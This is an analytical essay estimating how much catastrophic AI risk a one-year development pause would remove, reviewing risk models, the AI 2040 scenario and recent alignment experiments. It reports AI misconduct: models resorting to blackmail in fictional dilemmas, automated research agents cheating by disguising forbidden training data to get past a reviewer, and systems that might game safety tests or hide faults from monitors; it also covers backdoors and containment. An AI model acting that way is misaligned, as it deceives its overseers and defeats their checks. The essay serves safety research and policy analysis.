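A constant safety progress rate is unrealistic if researchers learn much more from some systems than from others. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into phases. Phase 1 lasts until a system capable of AGI exists. Researchers have to work with weaker systems during this phase and make moderate progress. Phase 2 begins when they can study the real system, and it has four parts:

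- In Phase 2a, which lasts weeks to months, progress is very rapid.
- In Phase 2b, which lasts about a year, it is still fast, but researchers have already made the easiest improvements.
- In Phase 2c, which lasts several years, it slows to about the Phase 1 rate.
- In Phase 2d, which continues indefinitely, it is very slow.

The calculation is the same as before, except that k differs between phases. To get the total reduction, one multiplies each phase's k by the time spent in that phase, adds the products, and puts the sum into the exponential.

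The amount of risk a one-year pause removes can depend heavily on when it happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk would be 20% at launch, and that it falls at a rate of 10% a year in Phase 1, 80% a year for the first three months of Phase 2, and 40% a year for the next nine months. A year added to Phase 1 removes 2 percentage points. A year at the start of Phase 2 removes about 11, more than half of them in the first three months. If the rate then drops back to 10%, a second year removes only 0.9 points.

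Bostrom finds that in most of the cases he considers, the best pause at the start of Phase 2 lasts months or a few years. After that, the extra safety isn't worth the additional deaths.

He also lets the decision-maker change the length of Phase 1, and the results often count against pausing now. In many cases, it is best to get through Phase 1 faster than would happen by default, sometimes in order to pause during Phase 2. In one scenario, Phase 1 would last five years by default, but for some starting risks the optimal launch time in the model is after only 1.3 years. This is because the same number of people die during a year in either phase, but a year in Phase 2 improves safety much more.

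I think this result depends on the assumption that progress jumps when the real system appears. If the rate stayed at 10% throughout, there would be no burst of progress to hurry towards. The model also assumes that the decision-maker can stop at the start of Phase 2. A developer that hurried through Phase 1 and then found three rivals at the same point might not get the pause that made hurrying worthwhile.

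The death rate may also change during the delay. Bostrom calculates that if new treatments cut it by 90% within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year wait at today's rate. If the death rate instead doubled because AI had made the world more dangerous, the best pause would be somewhat shorter.

### Adding safety tests

Unlike the models so far, Bostrom's last model assumes that nobody knows how risky the system is. When Phase 2 begins, the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Safety work lowers the true risk, and developers test the system each time that risk has fallen by another 20%. If the risk at that point is 30%, the system has a 30% chance of failing the test.

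The first test comes when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Updating on the result with Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 24% if the system passes and raises it to 64% if it fails. After more safety work and a second passed test, the estimate is 13%, compared with 32% for a developer who did the same safety work without testing.

The benefit of the tests comes from launching the safer systems and holding back the rest, since testing doesn't make any system safer. About half of all systems would pass both tests. A developer who launched only those would run a 13% risk at launch, compared with 32% for a developer who launched every system on schedule.

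If development resumes on a fixed date regardless of test results, a one-year pause gets the benefit of the safety work but not of using tests to distinguish safer systems from riskier ones. Bostrom concludes that it is better to choose a policy that responds to evidence than a launch date. Under the best policy in his calculations, launch usually comes within a year or two unless the system starts out very risky. Testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by reducing the risk at launch. The improvement is small in percentage terms, which he attributes partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

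The model overstates the value of testing in one respect, because it assumes that a system behaves the same way during a test as it does otherwise. A system that could recognise a test and behave well until it ended would pass more often than its risk warranted, so each pass would be weaker evidence of safety.

### Models of spending and growth

A model can also treat risk as depending on safety spending instead of time. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks what share of a country's output should be spent on making it safer. He splits the risk into a part that no amount of spending can remove and a part that falls exponentially as spending rises. In his baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones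 assumes this last figure, which plays the same role as the safety progress rate.

With these inputs, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of output every year for ten years. To allow for uncertainty, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the effectiveness of spending at random between 0% and 99%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output and was zero in about a third of the simulations. It drops to zero when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Making spending five times less effective than in the baseline is enough to bring it to zero. Giving weight to a future population the size of today's raises optimal spending in the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%.

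The recommended amounts look too high by Jones's own valuation. In the baseline case, spending a year's output removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At $10 million a life, that is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's consumption is about $56,000 per person. On those terms, spending more than a year and a half's output seems hard to justify. The amounts are probably this high because the model counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of the lost consumption. If it counted all ten, the baseline recommendation would be zero.

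This doesn't affect his valuation of about $100,000 per person for each percentage point of risk, which depends only on the value of a life. But it makes the headline percentages poor evidence for how much a pause could reasonably cost.

Jones earlier modeled how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. Bostrom notes that Houlden extended the model in 2024 to include economic growth without AI and safety progress from pausing. In a model like this, a pause can make every later year safer. If society ran the AI for 20 years at a risk of 1% a year, the total risk would be about 18%. A pause that lowered the yearly risk to 0.9% would reduce the total to about 16.5%. But the pause would also delay growth, so its value depends on both how much the risk falls and how much people care about becoming richer.

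### Where the safety progress rate comes from

Most of these models give no reasons for the rates they use. An exception is *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. Progress slows as the easy problems get solved, but speeds up as the number of researchers grows and as their experiments become more relevant because the systems they study are closer to superintelligence. The paper guesses that these effects would roughly cancel out, so the risk would fall in a straight line until the problem is solved after about 50 years.

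The paper puts the total risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 0.0001% a year, so a one-percentage-point gain is ten thousand times larger. The author thinks the best argument for hurrying is that other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, may be much more dangerous than these natural causes. The author would favour an earlier superintelligence only if each year without one added more than about one percentage point of other risk.

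From a baseline risk of 50%, a straight-line fall of 1 percentage point a year is almost identical in the first year to an exponential fall with k = 0.02. From a baseline of 10%, the straight line still gives a 1-point reduction in the first year, while the exponential gives 0.2 points. The choice of curve can therefore change the estimate by a factor of five, even when both curves give the same reduction for the year used to set the rate.

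One point a year is also a twentieth of Greenblatt's estimate, but both could be right under Bostrom's phases, because they describe different years. The 2022 figure is for ordinary research by a small field, without access to anything like the dangerous system. Greenblatt's is for a year in which a company puts its resources into safety work at around the time AI can do the work of its researchers.

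The phases don't show that both are right, though, because Bostrom also assumed the size of the burst. Nobody can measure the safety progress rate directly, since that would require launching many superintelligences before and after a year of safety work and counting the catastrophes. Researchers can measure narrower effects, such as how much a year of work reduces deception in existing models. Converting such a measurement into a value of k requires judging how much of the danger from a superintelligence the measured behaviour represents, and a mistake in that judgement directly affects the estimate of how many points a year of pause removes.

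## When the year falls and what it would be spent on

The rate of safety progress depends on when the year comes and how people use it. Bostrom's phases include an assumed burst of learning once researchers can study a system capable of AGI. People who write scenarios and staged plans explain their reasoning in more detail, because they have to set out who does what and in which order. But their plans don't measure the rate of progress, because the writers decide whether each plan succeeds. The plans are useful mainly for checking whether the proposed steps would fit into twelve months.

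### Waiting until AI can do the research

Greenblatt makes the most explicit case for a late pause. He would begin it once AI can do the safety work itself. The pause would freeze only the general ability of AI systems, so companies could keep selling existing systems and perhaps train cheaper or faster ones of the same ability.

Without a pause, he thinks people might have only a few months to work on alignment after AI takes over AI research, before they have to hand the problem to AI systems or do something worse. Between 3% and 20% of the effort in those months would go to safety, and he uses 7% for his example. A two-year delay with about 70% of the effort going to alignment would give ten times as much time and ten times the share of effort.

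Together, the two tenfold increases give a hundred times as much safety work. Two years is ten times "a few months" only if the default is about two and a half months, so a one-year pause at 70% would give fifty times as much work.

Greenblatt gives no formula for converting work into lower risk, but his estimates imply a rough one. Suppose that each doubling of safety work removes the same share of the risk. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so if a two-year pause halves the risk, each doubling removes about 10%. Applied to his 30% baseline, this made-up rule gives:

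| Safety work after AI research is automated | Work compared with the default | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Two and a half months at 7% (default) | 1× | 30% |
| One year at 7% | 5× | 24% |
| Two and a half months at 70% | 10× | 21% |
| One year at 70% | 50× | 17% |
| Two years at 70% | 100× | 15% |

A one-year pause removes about 13 points of catastrophic risk if the company also moves most of its effort to safety, and about 6 if it doesn't. Moving the effort without pausing removes 9. A second year of pausing removes less than 2 more points. If a two-year pause removes only a third of the risk, which is Greenblatt's lower figure, then a one-year pause combined with the move to safety removes about 9 points instead of 13.

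The gain would also be smaller at a company that already put 20% of its effort into safety, because going to 70% would be a 3.5-fold increase instead of a tenfold one. The calculation also leaves out everything researchers learn before AI takes over the research. Greenblatt expects substantial alignment work in that period, but he thinks it may not transfer to much stronger systems. If it does transfer, the pause would add proportionally less to the total.

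Greenblatt's case is strongest if capabilities would otherwise jump from human level to far beyond it in less than a year. Barnett objects to pauses partly because he thinks they would interrupt the feedback from real-world use that safety research needs. Greenblatt replies that a very fast transition would interrupt it anyway. Once AI systems were good enough to take over safety work, developers might have only a few months before they had to rely on them, which is too short to learn how well the systems do it. The work would also include open-ended tasks whose results people can't check directly, so some problems might show up only after the handover.

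If the transition would take two and a half years without a pause, a pause would achieve much less. Under the rule above, a further year at the same share of effort would remove about 1.5 percentage points from a 30% risk, and the risk would probably be lower than 30% to begin with. The value of a late pause therefore depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress at least as much as on anything about alignment.

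### Starting sooner

The main objection to waiting to pause is that an AI able to do the hard parts of safety research may already be too dangerous to trust with that work. People who hold this view want the pause to happen while AI systems are still weak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction and wants governments to build the ability to impose one.

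Some alignment research also gains nothing from stronger models. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* cites the conceptual work of the institute and of independent researchers such as John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes. The commenter thinks computing power is nearly useless for this work and will probably remain so for a few decades. A one-year pause would help such research as much now as later.

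Conceptual work may also be hard to speed up by adding people. If a theory needs five steps that each take eight months and build on the one before, it takes 40 months whether ten people work on it or a thousand. A company that moved 70% of its staff to alignment at the last minute couldn't make up for the lost years. Defenders of a late pause can answer that AI systems thinking a hundred times as fast as humans would do the same work in 12 days. That is true only if the systems are good at conceptual research and honest about their results, so the argument again depends on whether people can trust them.

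One year doesn't achieve much on the early pausers' own assumptions, though. The same commenter sees a 98% chance of extinction or loss of control if the big companies continue on their present path, and wants as much delay as possible so that somebody might come up with "some miracle". Someone with that view should expect a one-year pause to remove very little risk unless it leads to many more years of delay.

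Another reason to start early is that governments could miss the right moment for a late pause. Kokotajlo's median forecast has AI research fully automated by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours, while his team's scenario has it happening in 2030. Companies would also see the signs before anyone else did. In the scenario's unrestrained race, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI takes over coding. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, estimates that the technology for monitoring other countries' data centres would take one to two years to get ready. A government that began work on it when AI took over coding would probably finish too late.

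This is an argument for preparing early, which governments can do without stopping any training. They can also start building institutions without a pause. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If institutions are that slow, the work needs to begin well before a pause.

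Misuse is a stronger reason to pause early. A pause leaves existing models in use, so a later pause leaves people with more dangerous ones. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, a pause that began two years after his warning would hold AI at a level where that danger already existed.

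If a pause comes too early, researchers may have little to learn from. Ball (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei considers the 2023 call for a pause premature, and compares studying the alignment of models from that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". That would make now a reasonable time to slow down, some way before AI research is automated.

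### What AI 2040 does with ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A* goes through its decade of delay year by year. The consultant Ryuta Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, has compiled its timeline:

| Years | What happens in the scenario | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China halt new training runs and declare their AI chips | Inspectors confirm that neither side is hiding more than about 1% of its computing power |
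| 2030–2035 | Training resumes under shared limits, and companies publish almost all their research | Outsiders check how companies train each model, and AI gradually reaches the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | Countries stop making AI more capable | Expert-level AI systems work on alignment under guard |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits | Developers move carefully towards superintelligence |

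The alignment work has four stages. First, developers build strong controls, with separately trained AI systems watching each other and teams of people trying to break the defences. Second, they use better training data and methods for looking inside models to make expert-level AI systems that are honest and cooperative, though not necessarily in every situation. Third, huge numbers of those systems do alignment research. Fourth, the systems help design AI that people can understand much better or even prove safe.

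Safety during the middle stages depends on containment, because nobody yet knows whether the AI systems are aligned. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards who search people for storage devices as they enter and leave. Researchers also create misaligned AI systems on purpose to see what they do. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops at expert level.

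Kokotajlo gives three reasons why the process takes so long. Developers may have to stop several times, and sometimes repeat a training run with a different design. Making a model safe may slow its training. And an intelligent, misaligned system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers can't just run it, see what goes wrong and fix it.

Very little of this would fit into one year. A twelve-month international pause would end at about the time the two countries in the scenario trust each other's chip counts and are ready to restart research. A single company or country could skip the inspections and start safety work immediately, but it could pause only for as long as its lead allowed. Plan A also lets the pause at expert level continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, whereas a one-year pause would end regardless.

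Alexander gives three reasons the plan doesn't go even slower: arms-control treaties tend to collapse, the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss could support a secret project, and better technology will eventually let small laboratories train dangerous AI. These dangers take about a decade or more to become serious, so they are much stronger objections to a very long pause than to a one-year pause.

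### The risk figures attached to the plan

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated how each of the project's plans would turn out if the United States tried it from early 2029. The figures here are second-hand, from Hamamoto's article. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The table shows the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, calculated from his estimates of the chance of avoiding one.

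| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | About 1 year | 75% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% |
| C+: domestic regulation as well | About 1.5 years | 55% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme | About 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% |

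Plan C takes only about a month longer than Plan D, yet the risk is 15 points lower. Most of that reduction must come from how the leading company behaves. Compared with Plan C, the slower plans remove between 5 and 13 points for each additional year. They also differ from Plan C in regulation, openness and international relations, so even this range doesn't isolate the effect of extra time.

Plan A involves a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 for Plan D. If each doubling of that work removes the same share of the risk, Lifland's figures imply a share of about 8%, close to the 6–10% that Greenblatt's estimates imply. Lifland and Greenblatt are two of the six authors, so their agreement is a sign of consistency more than independent support.

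Individual estimates for the shorter delays differ widely. For Plan C, Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover at about 20%, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who led the project, put it at about 70%. For Plan A, the estimates run from 19% to 30%. People who are pessimistic about a few months of safety work therefore expect much more from the following years than Greenblatt does. Even the lowest Plan A estimate is far above the 7% that Greenblatt (2025) gave for his own ten-year plan.

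### Objections to the plan

Some readers would prefer a complete halt, called Plan S. One person who spent months working on the project would choose either a halt of more than 25 years or a version of Plan A that restricts the supply of computing power. Another reader asked why Plan S left out raising human intelligence, and an author replied that a population-wide increase would be very unlikely even within 60 years. The project team is sympathetic to a halt and thinks it might be better than Plan A. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the team's main reservation, that even a well-run halt could collapse into another race within a decade or so.

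According to the paper, the choice depends on how stable the agreement is and on whether somewhat stronger AI would help with safety. A one-year pause is much less likely than a longer one to outlast the political will behind it, so the second question matters more. If researchers need stronger systems to make progress on safety, the race will restart after a year with not much more safety knowledge than before.

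Another objection is that data centre construction continues under Plan A. Kokotajlo accepts that if the agreement failed, companies could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The project's answer is to make sure that the new data centres are destroyed if the deal breaks down. Larsen defends the construction only if faster scaling brings large benefits, monitoring works, and the threat of destruction is reliable. A one-year pause would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because less hardware would pile up.

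The commenter who favours conceptual research also complains that the plan doesn't stop scientists from discovering a much more efficient learning algorithm, which could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The authors reply that the plan does try to slow such discoveries, and that forbidding researchers to share ideas would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another reader points out that if secrecy meant only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

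A consultant whom the project paid to criticise the scenario wanted every date after the agreement removed, because the pace should depend on how alignment research goes and what citizens want. He also doubts that AI will suddenly become powerful enough to dominate the world. He expects the AI industry to take 10 to 20 years to gain power, because AI has so far had modest effects outside the companies compared with its test scores. If he is right, there is much less reason for a late pause. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that speeding up AI research is probably AI's most important real-world effect.

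*A short summary of AI 2040* argues that the project pays too little attention to incentives for safety research, even though the plan succeeds only if somebody solves alignment. A one-year pause has the same weakness. If the year at 7% in the first table is typical, neglecting incentives would remove about half of the benefit.

### What company insiders want the time for

The July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier*, is less specific than any of these plans. In a passage quoted on Manton Reece's blog (2026), the signers say society might one day want extra time to deal with new risks, improve security and tighten oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after the letter's release and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

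The signers don't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and the passages Fortune (2026) quotes give no date or length for slower progress. In effect, they support preparing early for a delay whose timing they leave open.

Amodei (2026) went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that risk prevention can keep up. He isn't proposing to stop training, and he says "progress will still seem fast". He wants the time for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), more testing, and what he calls operational excellence. In his nearest thing to an estimate, quoted by the Indian Express, he says an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk that something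 goes seriously wrong" if companies used it to advance alignment.

That statement is more cautious than it sounds. It covers a delay of up to two years, depends on how companies use the time, and includes no baseline or number. It also refers to net delay, so companies working at half the normal speed would need two years to gain one year of delay. Amodei runs a company that was preparing to go public, though the proposal would restrict it as well as its competitors.

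His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. A company can take only the first step on its own. Ball highlights his admission that Anthropic chooses what to include in its published safety reports, though they are hundreds of pages long. Embedded evaluators could help determine whether a year of slower progress had been spent on safety.

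That September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for an end point based on results instead of a date. In a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, they urged companies to coordinate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of capabilities. Companies would still need a way to measure when that had happened.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful practice can make the risk acceptably small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards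 solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If Amodei is right, a year of better testing and training could remove a lot of risk with mostly existing methods, but if Mowshowitz is right, developers would have to find new methods during the year.

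## Alignment research without new frontier models

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about whether developers would spend a one-year pause refining existing safety methods or looking for new ones. Either way, developers would have to work with existing models. If alignment research stalls under those conditions, a pause removes hardly any risk. Several recent experiments help show whether it stalls, because researchers tried to correct a small, old or unchanging model and measured their progress.

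### The feedback-loop argument

Barnett thinks a pause would interrupt a feedback loop in which companies release new technology, people use it in new ways, and researchers learn from what goes wrong.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials in fictional dilemmas. They mostly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That training had been good enough for chatbots, but the gap began to matter when companies let models act on their own.

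A pause stops new models, but customers can keep giving existing ones more tools and authority, and researchers can study the results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has "far more exciting research directions than researchers". After Anthropic had largely trained its models not to blackmail, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched existing models for other failures and found several new kinds.

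Older models also remain useful to study. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were no longer Anthropic's strongest models, and Anthropic used the methods to train later models.

This reply to Barnett depends on the rules of the pause. Carlsmith notes that restraint is hard to design partly because it has to leave room for the alignment research it is supposed to allow time for. Nearly all the experiments below involved training an existing model a little further. The strictest rule described earlier, which reserves all computing power for customers, would have prohibited them.

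### Ten failures and five automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct test. The first version appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

The work, which came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested whether existing AI systems could do alignment research themselves. The automated researchers were copies of Claude Opus 4.8. They tried to correct small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and they worked on ten failures:

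| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Gives an answer it has reason to treat as false when under pressure |
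| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without admitting gaps in its knowledge |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before testing it. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The rules forbade agents from copying behaviour from a stronger model or training on test data, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code.

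Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed three quarters of its gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. They disqualified methods that made a model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, to check whether a fix worked on a test that nobody had optimised for.

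Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Most of the gains held up in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tests a model for misbehaviour in simulated conversations. However, the fixes did not generalise when the agents optimised for only one benchmark.

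### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, which the team implemented and scored in the same way. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

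Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic treats this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans had only one try. They could not revise their ideas in light of results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, and some attempts do well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better, with more time and resources.

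Anthropic's figures for deception make the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it is. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the methods from six human researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

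Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues had earlier found that assigning each agent a different direction helped, so the value of human guidance may depend on the problem.

### What this implies for a pause

The agents made progress on ten failures using only systems that a pause would leave running, which is evidence against the claim that research stalls without stronger models. They were also cheap to run. Chen and colleagues estimate about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 48 hours cost a little under $1,000, plus the graphics processors.

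But work this fast and cheap also gains the least from a pause. If agents can find a fix in two days, a developer can find it before the next release without a pause. Only safety work that wouldn't otherwise have been done in time counts as a benefit of the pause, and most of that is work that takes months.

Chen and colleagues expect more of the work to be like that. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If each attempt took three days, five agents would get through about 600 attempts in a year, only four times as many as they managed in two days on the small models. A developer in a race would probably release its next model long before that search ended.

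Holding models at their current level could also make automated researchers easier to supervise. A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents re-ran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some disguised forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, and it warns that future models may not.

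The researchers also tested a situation closer to the end of a pause, when existing models would have to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix the ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could write training data but not invent training methods. After more than 50 attempts, its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

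Anthropic calls this solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. That comparison is too generous because Sonnet 5 optimised for the same audit that produced the 65%, while the normal training covers many behaviours that the audit doesn't measure. The early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. The two models also scored almost the same on a general index of AI capability (156 and 158), so the result provides little evidence about aligning a model far more capable than its supervisor.

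### Whether fixes carry over to stronger models

A year of research on existing models lowers catastrophic risk only if the results apply to the more dangerous models that follow. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones used to develop them. That is encouraging, but all of those models were still small.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, presented in April 2026, describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem that stands in for humans supervising smarter AI. The agents had to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one that makes mistakes. A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means that it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods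 and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and a cost of about $18,000. The result was less encouraging when the team moved to a commercial model.

This was a large gain from extra effort on a fixed pair of models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. But one of the best methods gained only 0.5 points, within random noise, when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. They suspect they used the method badly, but they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data. Even on the same small models, one of two methods that worked on chat data failed on coding problems.

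Kutasov and colleagues show that a fix for misbehaviour in one situation can fail to carry over to others. They trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Yet training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma matched the improvement on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in a broader audit.

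*Position* (2025), which urges companies to release small versions of their large models, makes the more optimistic case for transfer. It cites work on steering vectors, adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour. Researchers found the vectors in models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translated them for much larger ones, where they typically came within 5–10% of vectors made directly for the larger model. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, but had to know which behaviour they wanted to change.

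Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint, measured how much harder the same correction becomes as models grow, using the formula

effort = a × N^α

where N is the number of parameters, and a and α are constants fitted to the data. If α is 1, correcting a model ten times larger takes ten times as much computing power. That is no larger a share of the budget if the cost of training the model also grows tenfold. If α is below 1, the share shrinks, and if it is above 1, the share grows. Canale used the same method on open models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters for most failures and 14 billion for a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger phrase. The third column follows from the fitted values.

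| What Canale corrected | Fitted α | Effort for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers to factual questions | −0.05 | About 0.9 times |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | About 3 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | About 8 times |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | About 10 times |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | Survived at four of five sizes |

The uncertainty ranges are wide, and Canale regards the results for sycophancy and the backdoor as undecided. The required effort also rose faster among the larger models, so the low values may not hold at the frontier. Still, the low values suggest that at least some known failures don't get disproportionately harder to correct as models grow. A pause could give researchers time to find a good recipe, though they would have to reapply it to each new model.

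Attackers would get the extra time too, because existing models would remain in use. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their computing power. But training models to resist attacks worked better on larger models, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

### How many people and how much computing power

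By a rough 2025 count, about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 were working on governance and other non-technical areas of safety. Technical safety includes more than alignment, so fewer than 600 people were doing the kind of research described here.

The technical field grew by about 26% a year over that period, which would add about 150 people to a field of 600 in an ordinary year. A pause could add more by freeing researchers who now work on capabilities. If all of the 1,300 or so employees who signed the July 2026 letter moved to technical safety, the field would roughly triple, but some of them already work on safety and others aren't researchers. New people would also need time to learn the field, which would use up part of a one-year pause.

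Computing power for safety research could increase by more than that. Companies rarely publish how much they give to it, so the available figures are assumptions and guesses. Gan's and Greenblatt's examples imply that a pause could multiply safety's share of computing power by 3.5 to 11, depending mostly on how large that share already was.

If staff only triples while computing power rises tenfold, some of the extra computing power will go to waste. If output grows with the square root of each, these increases give about 5.5 times as much work. With five times as long to do it, as in Greenblatt's example, that makes about 27 times the default amount of safety work, compared with the 50 times calculated earlier. Under the rule that each doubling of safety work removes about 10% of the remaining risk, a 30% risk falls to about 18% instead of 17%. The shortage of people adds only about one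 percentage point of risk, mostly because the rule has steeply diminishing returns.

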